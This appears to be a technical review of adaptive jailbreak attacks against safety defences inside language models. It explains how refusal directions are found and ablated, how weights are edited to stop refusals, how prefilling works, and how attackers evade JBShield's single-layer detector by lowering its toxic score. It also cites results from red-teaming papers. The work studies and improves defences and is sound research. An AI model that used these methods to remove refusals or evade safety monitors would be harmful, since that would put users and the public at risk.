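# Adaptive jailbreaks against single-layer safety interventions, and the case for spreading safety across layers and neurons

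## Safety edits inside a language model and attackers who adapt to them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large amount of text, then on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, so that it answers ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones, such as requests for help building a weapon. The part of this second stage that deals with dangerous requests is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from the model despite this training.

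Many defences against jailbreaks work on text, either rewording the user's prompt or checking the answer before the user sees it. Others work inside the model, on the numbers it computes while processing a request. These inner defences often act at one narrow place, such as one layer out of thirty-two or a small set of neurons, and are then called single-layer safety interventions. Such a defence takes little compute to run, and its developers know exactly where it acts. But an attacker who learns the place can search for inputs that yield a harmful answer while everything at that place looks normal. Several research groups have therefore turned to multi-layer safety representations, reading safety information from several layers at once or training it into several. How much this helps depends a good deal on what the attacker knows and can do.

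### Layers, neurons and directions

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, the successive processing stages of the model. The numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token are an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole process as a running sum:

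$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the running activation vector that each layer reads and adds to. The attention block (Attn) carries information between token positions. The feed-forward block (MLP) works on each position separately and reads $h'_\ell$, the stream after the attention block has added its output. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so the activation at layer 15 contains the embedding plus the outputs of the first fifteen layers. Later layers keep adding to the stream and can restore something that a defender removed at layer 15.

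The feed-forward block maps the stream's vector to a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, and maps the result back to the stream's width. Each coordinate of the longer vector is a neuron. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so changing one neuron may have unintended effects.

Researchers often study directions, which are patterns across many coordinates of a model's activations. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (2, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is the activation's component along the direction. Subtracting twice the direction from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is zero. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the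 same. The best-known case in safety research is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Barez and colleagues caution that even if a direction can push a model towards or away from refusing, it may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations at one layer of a model, for instance to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the probe does well, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see how the answers change.

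### Looking, pushing and retraining at one place

Some narrow defences monitor the model without changing it. They read the activations at one layer and block the request if those activations show signs of harm. A single-layer probe works this way, and so does JBShield, which checks single layers for traces of a jailbreak. The model can still write the harmful answer, so the attacker must get that answer while keeping the activations at the monitored layer classified as harmless.

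In steering, the defender changes activations while the model runs. A simple version adds the refusal direction to the residual stream at one layer, which makes the model more likely to refuse. If the defender adds it on every request, the model also becomes more likely to refuse harmless ones. If the steering instead depends on a signal that the request is harmful, an attacker can try to suppress that signal, so steering then has the same weakness as detection.

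The defender can also train a change into one place in the model and release the altered version. The standard example is circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content at chosen layers. The change becomes part of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This makes it harder to remove than detectors and steering steps, which are extra code that anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. An attacker may still find inputs that produce the harmful answer through internal processing that the training did not change.

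### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker has black-box access, meaning they can only send prompts and read replies, like an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot. An attacker with white-box access can also see the model's weights and activations and use them to compute gradients. A gradient measures how small changes to the input change the output, so the attacker can use it to guide the search for a prompt instead of guessing. The prompt must still consist of real tokens.

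An attacker who controls the input embeddings is not limited to the vocabulary's finite set of vectors. The embedding space is continuous, so the attacker can feed in vectors that correspond to no token. An attacker who controls the activations has more power and can change the residual stream partway through the model, for example by removing its component along the refusal direction. An attacker who controls the weights has the most power and can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

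A defense that withstands attackers who can edit activations should in principle also withstand those who can only write prompts, since anyone who can edit activations can also write a prompt. Resisting prompt attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to tampering. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six attacks that tamper with embeddings, activations or weights. One removal method, Representation Noising, lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge from 70% to 29%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 30%, so a tester who used only prompts would have judged the removal a success. The best tampering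 attack raised the score to 65%.

A successful attack by someone with deep access to a model does not prove that an attacker with less access could succeed, because an embedding that defeats a defence may not be close to any string of words. It is still a useful warning. In the same experiments, retraining did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, so its success gave a conservative upper estimate for prompt attacks. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models trained for refusal and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to establish whether one exists.

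For models whose weights anyone can download, the upper levels matter most. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 such models. Five were versions of Llama that other groups had hardened, using methods that included circuit breakers. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under its worst attack. A defence may well be useful on a model behind a company's interface but do little once anyone can download the same model.

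### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Testers usually express the strength of a defence as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The figure for the damage to ordinary users is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests, each with an attack, and 100 harmless ones, and gets these invented results:

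| Model | Harmful answers obtained | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 4 |
| Defence A | 20 | 7 |
| Defence B | 5 | 45 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

A defence has to be judged on both attack success and over-refusal, because the useless model in the last row scores best on the first and having no defence scores best on the second. The balance also depends on how rare attacks are. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and ten of them are attacks, defence A prevents four harmful answers a day but refuses about 300 more harmless requests than the undefended model. Defence B prevents five or six but refuses about 4,100 more.

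Real defences show the same trade-off. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence that wraps each prompt in protective instructions and has the model check its own answer before release. The "layers" in the title are these two steps, not layers of the network. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The test set's makers worded these prompts to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

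Attack success rates can mislead when attacks get different numbers of attempts, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. The rate counts the goals an attack reaches, however many attempts each one takes. If a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, then at least one of 392 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. In one published comparison, an attack that scored 89% had 392 answers per request to choose from, while an attack that scored 31% had only one, so the two figures measured different things.

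The judge, usually another language model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless, can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's labels nevertheless give average success rates of 60% and 46%, because its errors lean towards "harmful" on one system and "harmless" on the other. A small difference between two defences may therefore come entirely from the judge's errors.

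### Adaptive attacks: the lesson from image classifiers

The standard that researchers now apply to defences grew out of work on image classifiers. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake its content, and in the 2010s many groups published defences against such pictures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless for guiding an attacker's search, but pictures that fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the conditions that the defences' creators had set. One of the defences resized and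 padded each picture at random. Its creators had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

Their definition of an adaptive attack is still used. The attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, uses everything known about the defence, and is bound only by the threat model, which states the conditions under which the defence should hold. They also pointed out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its makers would have to show that no attack works to prove it secure. Combining defences did not solve this problem because, they noted, a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

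In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of new defences published with an adaptive test grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, almost all of which had passed such a test. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues also found that complicated defences often depend on one or two parts, and that attacking only those parts is both simpler and stronger. This is a concern for single-layer defences, and also for designs with many components, since only one of those components may matter.

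### Twelve language-model defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) brought this standard to language models. The team, which included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. The team used four kinds of attacker: gradient-guided search, a language model that improved by trial and reward, a search in which a language model kept rewriting its best attempts, and more than 500 people in a prize competition. They picked the attacks they thought most promising for each defence and assumed ample computing power.

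| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, 96% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case tried, 95% |

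Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their makers' reports. Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker less than one might expect. Against MELON, the automated search succeeded in 76% of cases with no such knowledge and 95% with full knowledge. PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but when it was used with Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%. The fixed attack that comes with the test set never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so the model would have looked perfectly safe on that test alone, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

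Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, and they warn against using the results to rank the twelve defences. Human attackers broke all 29 scenarios that were also given to the automated search, which broke 69% of them, but a scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded. The evidence is more limited for defences inside the model, because circuit breakers are the only one of the twelve that targets the model's internal representations. Most of the others address prompt injection.

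Adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed prompts partly because the attacker tries repeatedly. Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacking language model ten attempts per request, with black-box access. Success against their two-step defence rose from 9.7% on fixed prompts to 45.0% on Qwen, and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama. When they hid Qwen's replies from the attacker on a sample of 100 requests, it succeeded on 41, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. Fixed prompts can also rank defences wrongly. On Llama, two wordings of a protective instruction had similar attack success rates in the fixed test, at 8.0% and 7.0%, but with ten attempts the rates rose to 16.3% and 31.3%.

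However, an adaptive attack does not always score higher than a fixed one. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, it scored lower in a few cases, mostly against defences that were already weak. It makes sense to run both attacks and count the defence as having failed on a request if either succeeds.

The Qwen experiments also suggest that the benefit of adding a safeguard depends on its type. Adding a second protective instruction to the first lowered attack success on fixed prompts only from 20.3% to 18.3%, while a check on the finished answer lowered it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each safeguard relies on. Both instructions work only if the model obeys them, and under adaptive attack 73% of the requests that got past one also got past the other. The check on the answer runs in a fresh context, where the attacker's prompt is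 no longer present to influence it.

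## How much of a model's refusal depends on one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, even though refusal training adjusts weights throughout the model. Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, covered 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, and the result held in all of them. These models are old now, but much of the research on defences inside the model still starts from this result.

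### Finding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position, they averaged the activations over each set and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeated this at every layer, for each of the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. From these candidates they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a small separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour little. Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its own length gives $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which has length one. Directional ablation then subtracts from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ its component along that direction:

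$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that the averages are (5, 5) for harmful instructions and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference, $\mathbf{r}$, is (3, 4) and has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along this direction, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Removing the same direction from the harmless average also leaves (0.8, −0.6), as the earlier worked example showed, so ablation makes the two averages identical. In a real model, individual requests still differ along thousands of other coordinates, but the average difference between the two groups is gone. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ instead moves (2, 1) to (5, 5), so a harmless request now resembles an average harmful one.

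Both interventions worked as this picture predicts. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and refusals fell sharply after ablation. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ made the models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, Gemma 7B refused a question about the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation did little other damage. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest model of each family scored within 1.5 points of its original result, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. An attacker who has the weights can also edit them to remove $\mathbf{r}$ permanently, with the same effect.

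Some of the figures suggest that refusal didn't depend on this direction alone. Arditi and colleagues also measured attack success with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, where ablation succeeded on 79% of requests with it and 75% without it. For Llama-2 7B the figures were 23% and 80%, and for Llama-2 70B, 4% and 63%. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though further tests suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the gap. So a Llama 2 model without its refusal direction could still refuse most harmful requests when it had the default prompt. The prompt doesn't protect against someone who runs the model themselves, because they can leave it out.

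### One direction, many layers

Arditi and colleagues estimated the refusal direction at one layer but removed it at every layer and token position, so removing one direction was not a single-layer intervention. To add the direction, they changed only one layer. The likely reason for the difference is that the residual stream is a running sum, so an added vector carries through to later layers, but those layers can also write a removed direction back.

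Removing the refusal direction at a single layer can make a model refuse more often. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the direction from the output of layer 16 only in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model then refused 78 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. It newly refused 33 requests and newly complied with 17, and its answers remained coherent. Removing any of five random directions at the same layer changed no decisions, so the refusal direction did affect the model's decisions there.

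A change at one layer can still remove refusals. On the same model, Reblitz-Richardson also edited the output weights of one layer, chosen by trying several depths, so that they no longer wrote the refusal direction. The refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero. The two experiments used different layers and different kinds of edit, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Either way, a defender can't work out which layer to protect just from knowing that refusal has a direction.

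Many components can also contribute to a single direction. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from other token positions. By Reblitz-Richardson's measure of how specifically each head in OLMo-3 writes to the refusal direction, the strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supply 38% of everything written to the direction at the point that determines whether the model refuses. An attacker who can edit the residual stream doesn't need to find any of these components, because they all write to the same direction. Spreading refusal over more heads would not help against this attacker if those heads still wrote to that direction.

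### Why refusal may be so concentrated

One possible cause is that refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals that often open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, worked out how this repetition affects a model's activations and tested the explanation on OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the same institute as OLMo-3.

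The argument starts at the last layer, where the model turns its activation into probabilities for the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, and the token becomes more probable as the activation moves towards that vector. For training example $i$, the gradient of the training error with respect to the last activation is

$$\mathbf{g}_i = -\mathbf{w}_i + \bar{\mathbf{w}}_i$$

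where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the output vector of the refusal's first token and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}_i$ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Training reduces the error by moving against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards $\mathbf{w}_i$. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, every harmful request gets a push towards the same vector, whatever the request is about. If the refusals begin in different ways, the pushes point in different directions.

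To measure how concentrated the result is, Labunets took the activation for each harmful prompt, subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts, and stacked the results as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of such a matrix measure how far its rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, from the most important to the least. The stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square:

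$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values (10, 1, 1) has a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.02. One with singular values (6, 6, 6) has a stable rank of (36 + 36 + 36) / 36 = 3. Both matrices have rank 3, and their sums of squared singular values are close, at 102 and 108. But deleting the leading direction removes 98% of the first sum and only a third of the second. When the stable rank is near 1, an attacker can remove almost all of this sum by deleting one direction.

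Labunets proved that the stable rank of the training targets, the list of first tokens that the model should learn to produce, is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals open with the same token, 2 if the most common token opens half of them, and 16 if sixteen tokens are equally common. The stable rank of the activations differs from this value because the model's existing predictions and its later layers distort it. In OLMo-2-1B, the stable ranks of the refusal activations were only about 1 to 3, on sets of 60 prompts.

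Several observations fit the account. Before any post-training, OLMo-2-1B almost never refused, and removing the direction made almost no difference. The model had a working refusal direction after the first stage of post-training, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Labunets also took single small training steps on individual prompts. On average, in the middle layer used to estimate the direction, steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way.

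In the closest thing to a causal test, Labunets trained copies of a model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The copies learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and Labunets stopped training each copy once it refused about 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed their refusal direction. This is an easy change for a developer to make, but the evidence comes from one small model. Labunets estimated each direction on the same prompts used to test its removal, which favours the attacker, but did not try removing several directions at once, and that might undo the benefit. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. Other groups train models directly to keep refusing when the direction is missing.

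Two smaller results also connect refusal directions with the wording of refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer. Nearly all these replies begin with "As" and a remark about the model's knowledge cutoff, and the ten tokens that the corresponding direction favours most are all versions of the word "as". This is only a parallel, because these refusals concern missing knowledge and not harm. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing part of the refusal direction at a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, cut outright refusals from 20 to 15 out of 20 harmful prompts. In three of the other five cases, the model changed the subject without complying, so a test that only counts stock refusal phrases would overstate the damage. Arditi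 and colleagues counted such phrases but also used a separate classifier to check whether the answers were harmful.

### Models that lose less, and models that differ

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the clearest exception so far. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a refusal direction at the end of the prompt and removed it, which turned only 4% of refusals on new requests into coherent compliance. Removing a direction estimated at the last token of the reasoning changed no refusals. Removing one averaged over the whole reasoning text eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the model write nonsense, so Reblitz-Richardson did not count it as a success. These results show that the usual ways of finding a refusal direction are not enough for this model, though a suitable direction may still exist.

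Llama-3.1-8B falls in between. The weight edit that took refusals to zero on OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B lowered them only from 90% to 47.5% on Llama. It also reduced Llama's accuracy on 48 moral judgement scenarios from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. Reblitz-Richardson proposes that refusal in Llama draws on a broad range of moral content, whereas in OLMo-3 it depends mostly on a single signal of harm, so removing the direction from Llama also damages its moral judgement. If so, an attacker who removes refusal loses more of the model's useful abilities when they share a direction with refusal. The evidence for this is thin because the comparison covers only four models, which also differ in size, training data and architecture. The edit was also narrower than the one used by Arditi and colleagues, who changed every layer, so a wider edit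 might remove more of Llama's refusals.

The direction might also vary by chance between models that differ only in the randomness of their training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Twelve of their models, each with a billion weights, came from three pretraining runs on the same data. The runs differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then made four versions of each run's model, using the same safety training and changing only the order of the examples.

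Removing each model's own refusal direction reduced refusals in all twelve models. On average, the share of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 26% to 94%, while removing a random direction changed it by at most 2.5 percentage points. Refusal therefore depended heavily on one direction in every model. But these directions were similar only between models that shared a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was 0.95 between models from the same run and −0.02 between models from different runs.

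The best layer and token position for estimating the direction also varied between models. When Chang and colleagues applied the selection rules from the original refusal-direction work, no combination of layer and position passed in all twelve models, and the most successful one passed in five. When they used that combination for every model, the share of harmful requests not refused at least doubled in ten. In the other two, the share reached only about 45%, compared with at least 95% when they chose the layer and position separately for each model.

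Removing a direction taken from another pretraining run had almost no effect when the direction was used unchanged. After a rotation was fitted to line up the two models' activations, removing the rotated direction had, on average, about 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. The models seem to have learned something similar but to represent it in different coordinates. A developer who fits a probe or a steering vector to one model therefore can't just copy it to another, even if both had the same data and training. This variation gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can estimate the direction again for each model.

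*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open-weight models with their predecessors and finds that removing refusal directions, informally called abliteration, has not become uniformly harder. It also cautions that even when a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may need to remove only one.

### Whether jailbreaks suppress the same direction

The attacks discussed so far require editing activations or weights, but most jailbreakers can only write prompts. Whether the refusal direction matters to them depends on what a successful prompt does inside the model. Arditi and colleagues tested a string of characters that makes Qwen 1.8B comply when added after a harmful request. Across 128 harmful requests, the activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction without the string, but looked much like those for harmless requests with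 it. A random string of the same length had no such effect. With the jailbreak string, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. In this case, the prompt had roughly the same effect as ablating the direction, but the result rests on one string and one small model.

Chang and colleagues found broader, though less direct, evidence in twelve models. Across several thousand jailbreak prompts, a model was more likely to comply when the prompt's activation had a smaller component along the model's refusal direction. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to −0.78 at the layer they had fixed for all models. Squaring them suggests that the direction accounts for 30% to 61% of the variation among prompts. That is a lot for a single number measured at one layer, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. A correlation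 also can't show that the smaller component caused the compliance.

Models also differ more in which jailbreaks work on them than a single shared weakness would suggest. In a larger set of 150 models, Chang and colleagues calculated how often each prompt got past refusal. These rates correlated at 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run and at 0.81 between models from different runs on the same data. Of 91 ready-made jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run and 27% of pairs from different runs. The automatic judge often mistook refusals for compliance on these prompts, but hand labels on four of the models still showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

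Probe results are another reason to doubt that every jailbreak works by suppressing one direction. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed. The probes did well on the kinds of attack they had been trained on but poorly on other kinds. If all the attacks suppressed the same direction, a probe that had found it from some of them should have worked on the rest.

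The two sets of findings can both be right. Different attacks may first change different things in the model but eventually lower the same refusal signal. A probe trained on one family of attacks could then learn the early changes specific to that family and miss the shared effect. Even so, a developer can't assume that a detector trained on known jailbreaks will catch a new kind, or that protecting the refusal direction will stop every attack.

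### Prefilling and the limits of natural redundancy

The shared-direction account explains prefilling attacks poorly. The attacker starts the model's answer with a short compliant opening, which the model then continues. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested prefilling mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. Yet a probe at the last token of the prompt still detected harm in the requests that the model answered. Their average harm score was 0.975, about the same as the 0.966 for requests it refused without the attack. Harmless requests scored 0.055.

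The high score is expected because the model processes the prompt before the prefilled opening, and later text can't change the prompt's activations. It means that a strong internal signal of harm does not guarantee a refusal, and that prefilling can't hide a request from a detector that reads the prompt. Kwon's probe would need more work before it could serve as such a detector, because it gave an average score of only 0.49 to harmful requests worded differently from its training data.

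Kwon then tried to restore refusal during the attack by adding a single direction for harm to the activations over the answer. This brought refusals back to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. Kwon also measured the whole average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it complies under attack, and added it over the first half of the answer. This brought refusals back to 74% on new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Both interventions worked mainly through the early part of the answer. With the harm direction, changing only the first half restored as many refusals as changing the whole answer, and changing only the second half had little effect.

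Much of the attack's effect seems to come from ordinary text continuation. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefilled opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text resulted in a refusal rate of only 1%. In the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had never had safety training, the same block reduced the share of answers containing harmful text from 64% to 25%. That model has no trained refusal to suppress, so the opening must make harmful text more likely in some more general way.

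Kwon found no single direction or component that cleanly controlled the decision to refuse, and describes the decision as distributed across the model. In the Qwen models, the best single direction predicted refusal with a score of 0.73, where chance is 0.5, while a probe using the whole activation reached about 0.85. SmolLM2, a small model from another family, did have a single direction for the decision. The Qwen results do not necessarily contradict the success of directional ablation on other Qwen models, because Kwon looked for a direction among closely matched requests, while the standard refusal direction comes from the much broader contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

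Redundancy of this kind helps when one part fails and the others can still produce a refusal. But prefilling changes the text from which the model computes everything that follows, so all the parts that contribute to refusal can fail together. Bayoumi and colleagues found the same problem outside the model, where two protective instructions mostly failed on the same requests.

Reblitz-Richardson could hardly reduce GPT-OSS-20B's refusals by removing a direction. But prefilling the model's reasoning with an argument that the request was harmless made it comply with six of ten requests it had otherwise refused, and with five of ten in a repeat test. Ten requests are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they are enough to show that a model can resist the removal of a direction and still be vulnerable to prefilling.

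## JBShield's single-layer checks and a detector that compares layers

The prefilling experiments showed that a model can answer a request even though its activations still mark the request as harmful. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) based their defence, *JBShield*, on this mismatch. They compared the activations of five open models on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts from nine attack methods. They concluded that jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place and add a second signal that makes the model more likely to comply.

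Zhang and colleagues interpreted the two signals by finding the vocabulary words closest to each. In layer 24 of Mistral-7B, a small open model, the signal of harm was closest to words such as "caution" and "warning". The second signal varied with the attack but was often close to "sure", "yes" or "understood". The researchers call the first signal the toxic concept and the second the jailbreak concept.

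### Two scores, each read at one layer

To set up JBShield, the defender needs 30 harmless prompts, 30 plain harmful ones and 30 jailbreak prompts made with one attack method. For the toxic concept, the defender compares activations at the last token of each prompt and picks the layer where harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. At that layer, the defender randomly pairs harmful with harmless prompts, subtracts the activations in each pair, and finds the single direction that captures most of the differences. This toxic direction, $\mathbf{v}_t$, is closely related to the refusal direction. The defender then repeats these steps with jailbreak and plain harmful prompts to get a jailbreak direction, $\mathbf{v}_j$, which has its own layer.

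A new prompt $x$ then receives two scores:

$$s_t = \cos\big(\mathbf{h}_t(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}},\ \mathbf{v}_t\big), \qquad s_j = \cos\big(\mathbf{h}_j(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}},\ \mathbf{v}_j\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}_j(x)$ are the prompt's last-token activations at the two chosen layers, and each $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is an average over the setup prompts at the same layer. JBShield flags the prompt only if $s_t$ and $s_j$ both reach their thresholds. The defender sets each threshold at the value that best separates the setup prompts.

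Suppose the harmless average is (2, 1) and the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activation (5, 5) differs from the average by (3, 4), which points exactly along the toxic direction, so its toxic score is 1. A prompt at (6, 1) differs by (4, 0) and scores 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, JBShield doesn't flag the second prompt, however high its jailbreak score is.

Requiring both scores to be high should keep JBShield from blocking two kinds of prompts unnecessarily. A plain harmful request should have only a high toxic score, and the defender can rely on the model to refuse it. A harmless request wrapped in an elaborate role-play should have only a high jailbreak score, and blocking it would be over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested the second case with 850 role-play jailbreaks whose harmful content they had replaced with harmless content. On Llama-3-8B, JBShield correctly let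 793 of them through. On Mistral-7B, it let through only 158, because most of the others still had high toxic scores despite their harmless content.

When JBShield detects a jailbreak, its mitigation stage adds the toxic direction to the model's activations at one chosen layer and subtracts the jailbreak direction at the other, so that the model writes its own refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the five models and nine attacks, detection accuracy averaged 95% and mitigation lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Mitigation lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by less than 2%.

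The JBShield paper also tests three adaptive attacks, all designed to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, with 50 prompts per attack and model. None succeeded on Llama-3-8B, and the highest success rate on any other model was 18%.

### Escaping through the toxic score

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the same defence on Llama-3-8B with far more success. Their attacker had white-box access to the model and also knew JBShield's directions and thresholds, but could only add text to the prompt. An attack counted as successful if JBShield failed to flag the prompt and a judge model rated the answer unsafe. They tried several aims on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set:

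| Attacker's aim | Requests for which the search produced a prompt | Undetected prompts with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken refusal only | 98 | 6 |
| Lower the jailbreak score only | 100 | 0 |
| Lower the toxic score only | 94 | 47 |
| Lower the toxic score and weaken refusal | 88 | 47 |

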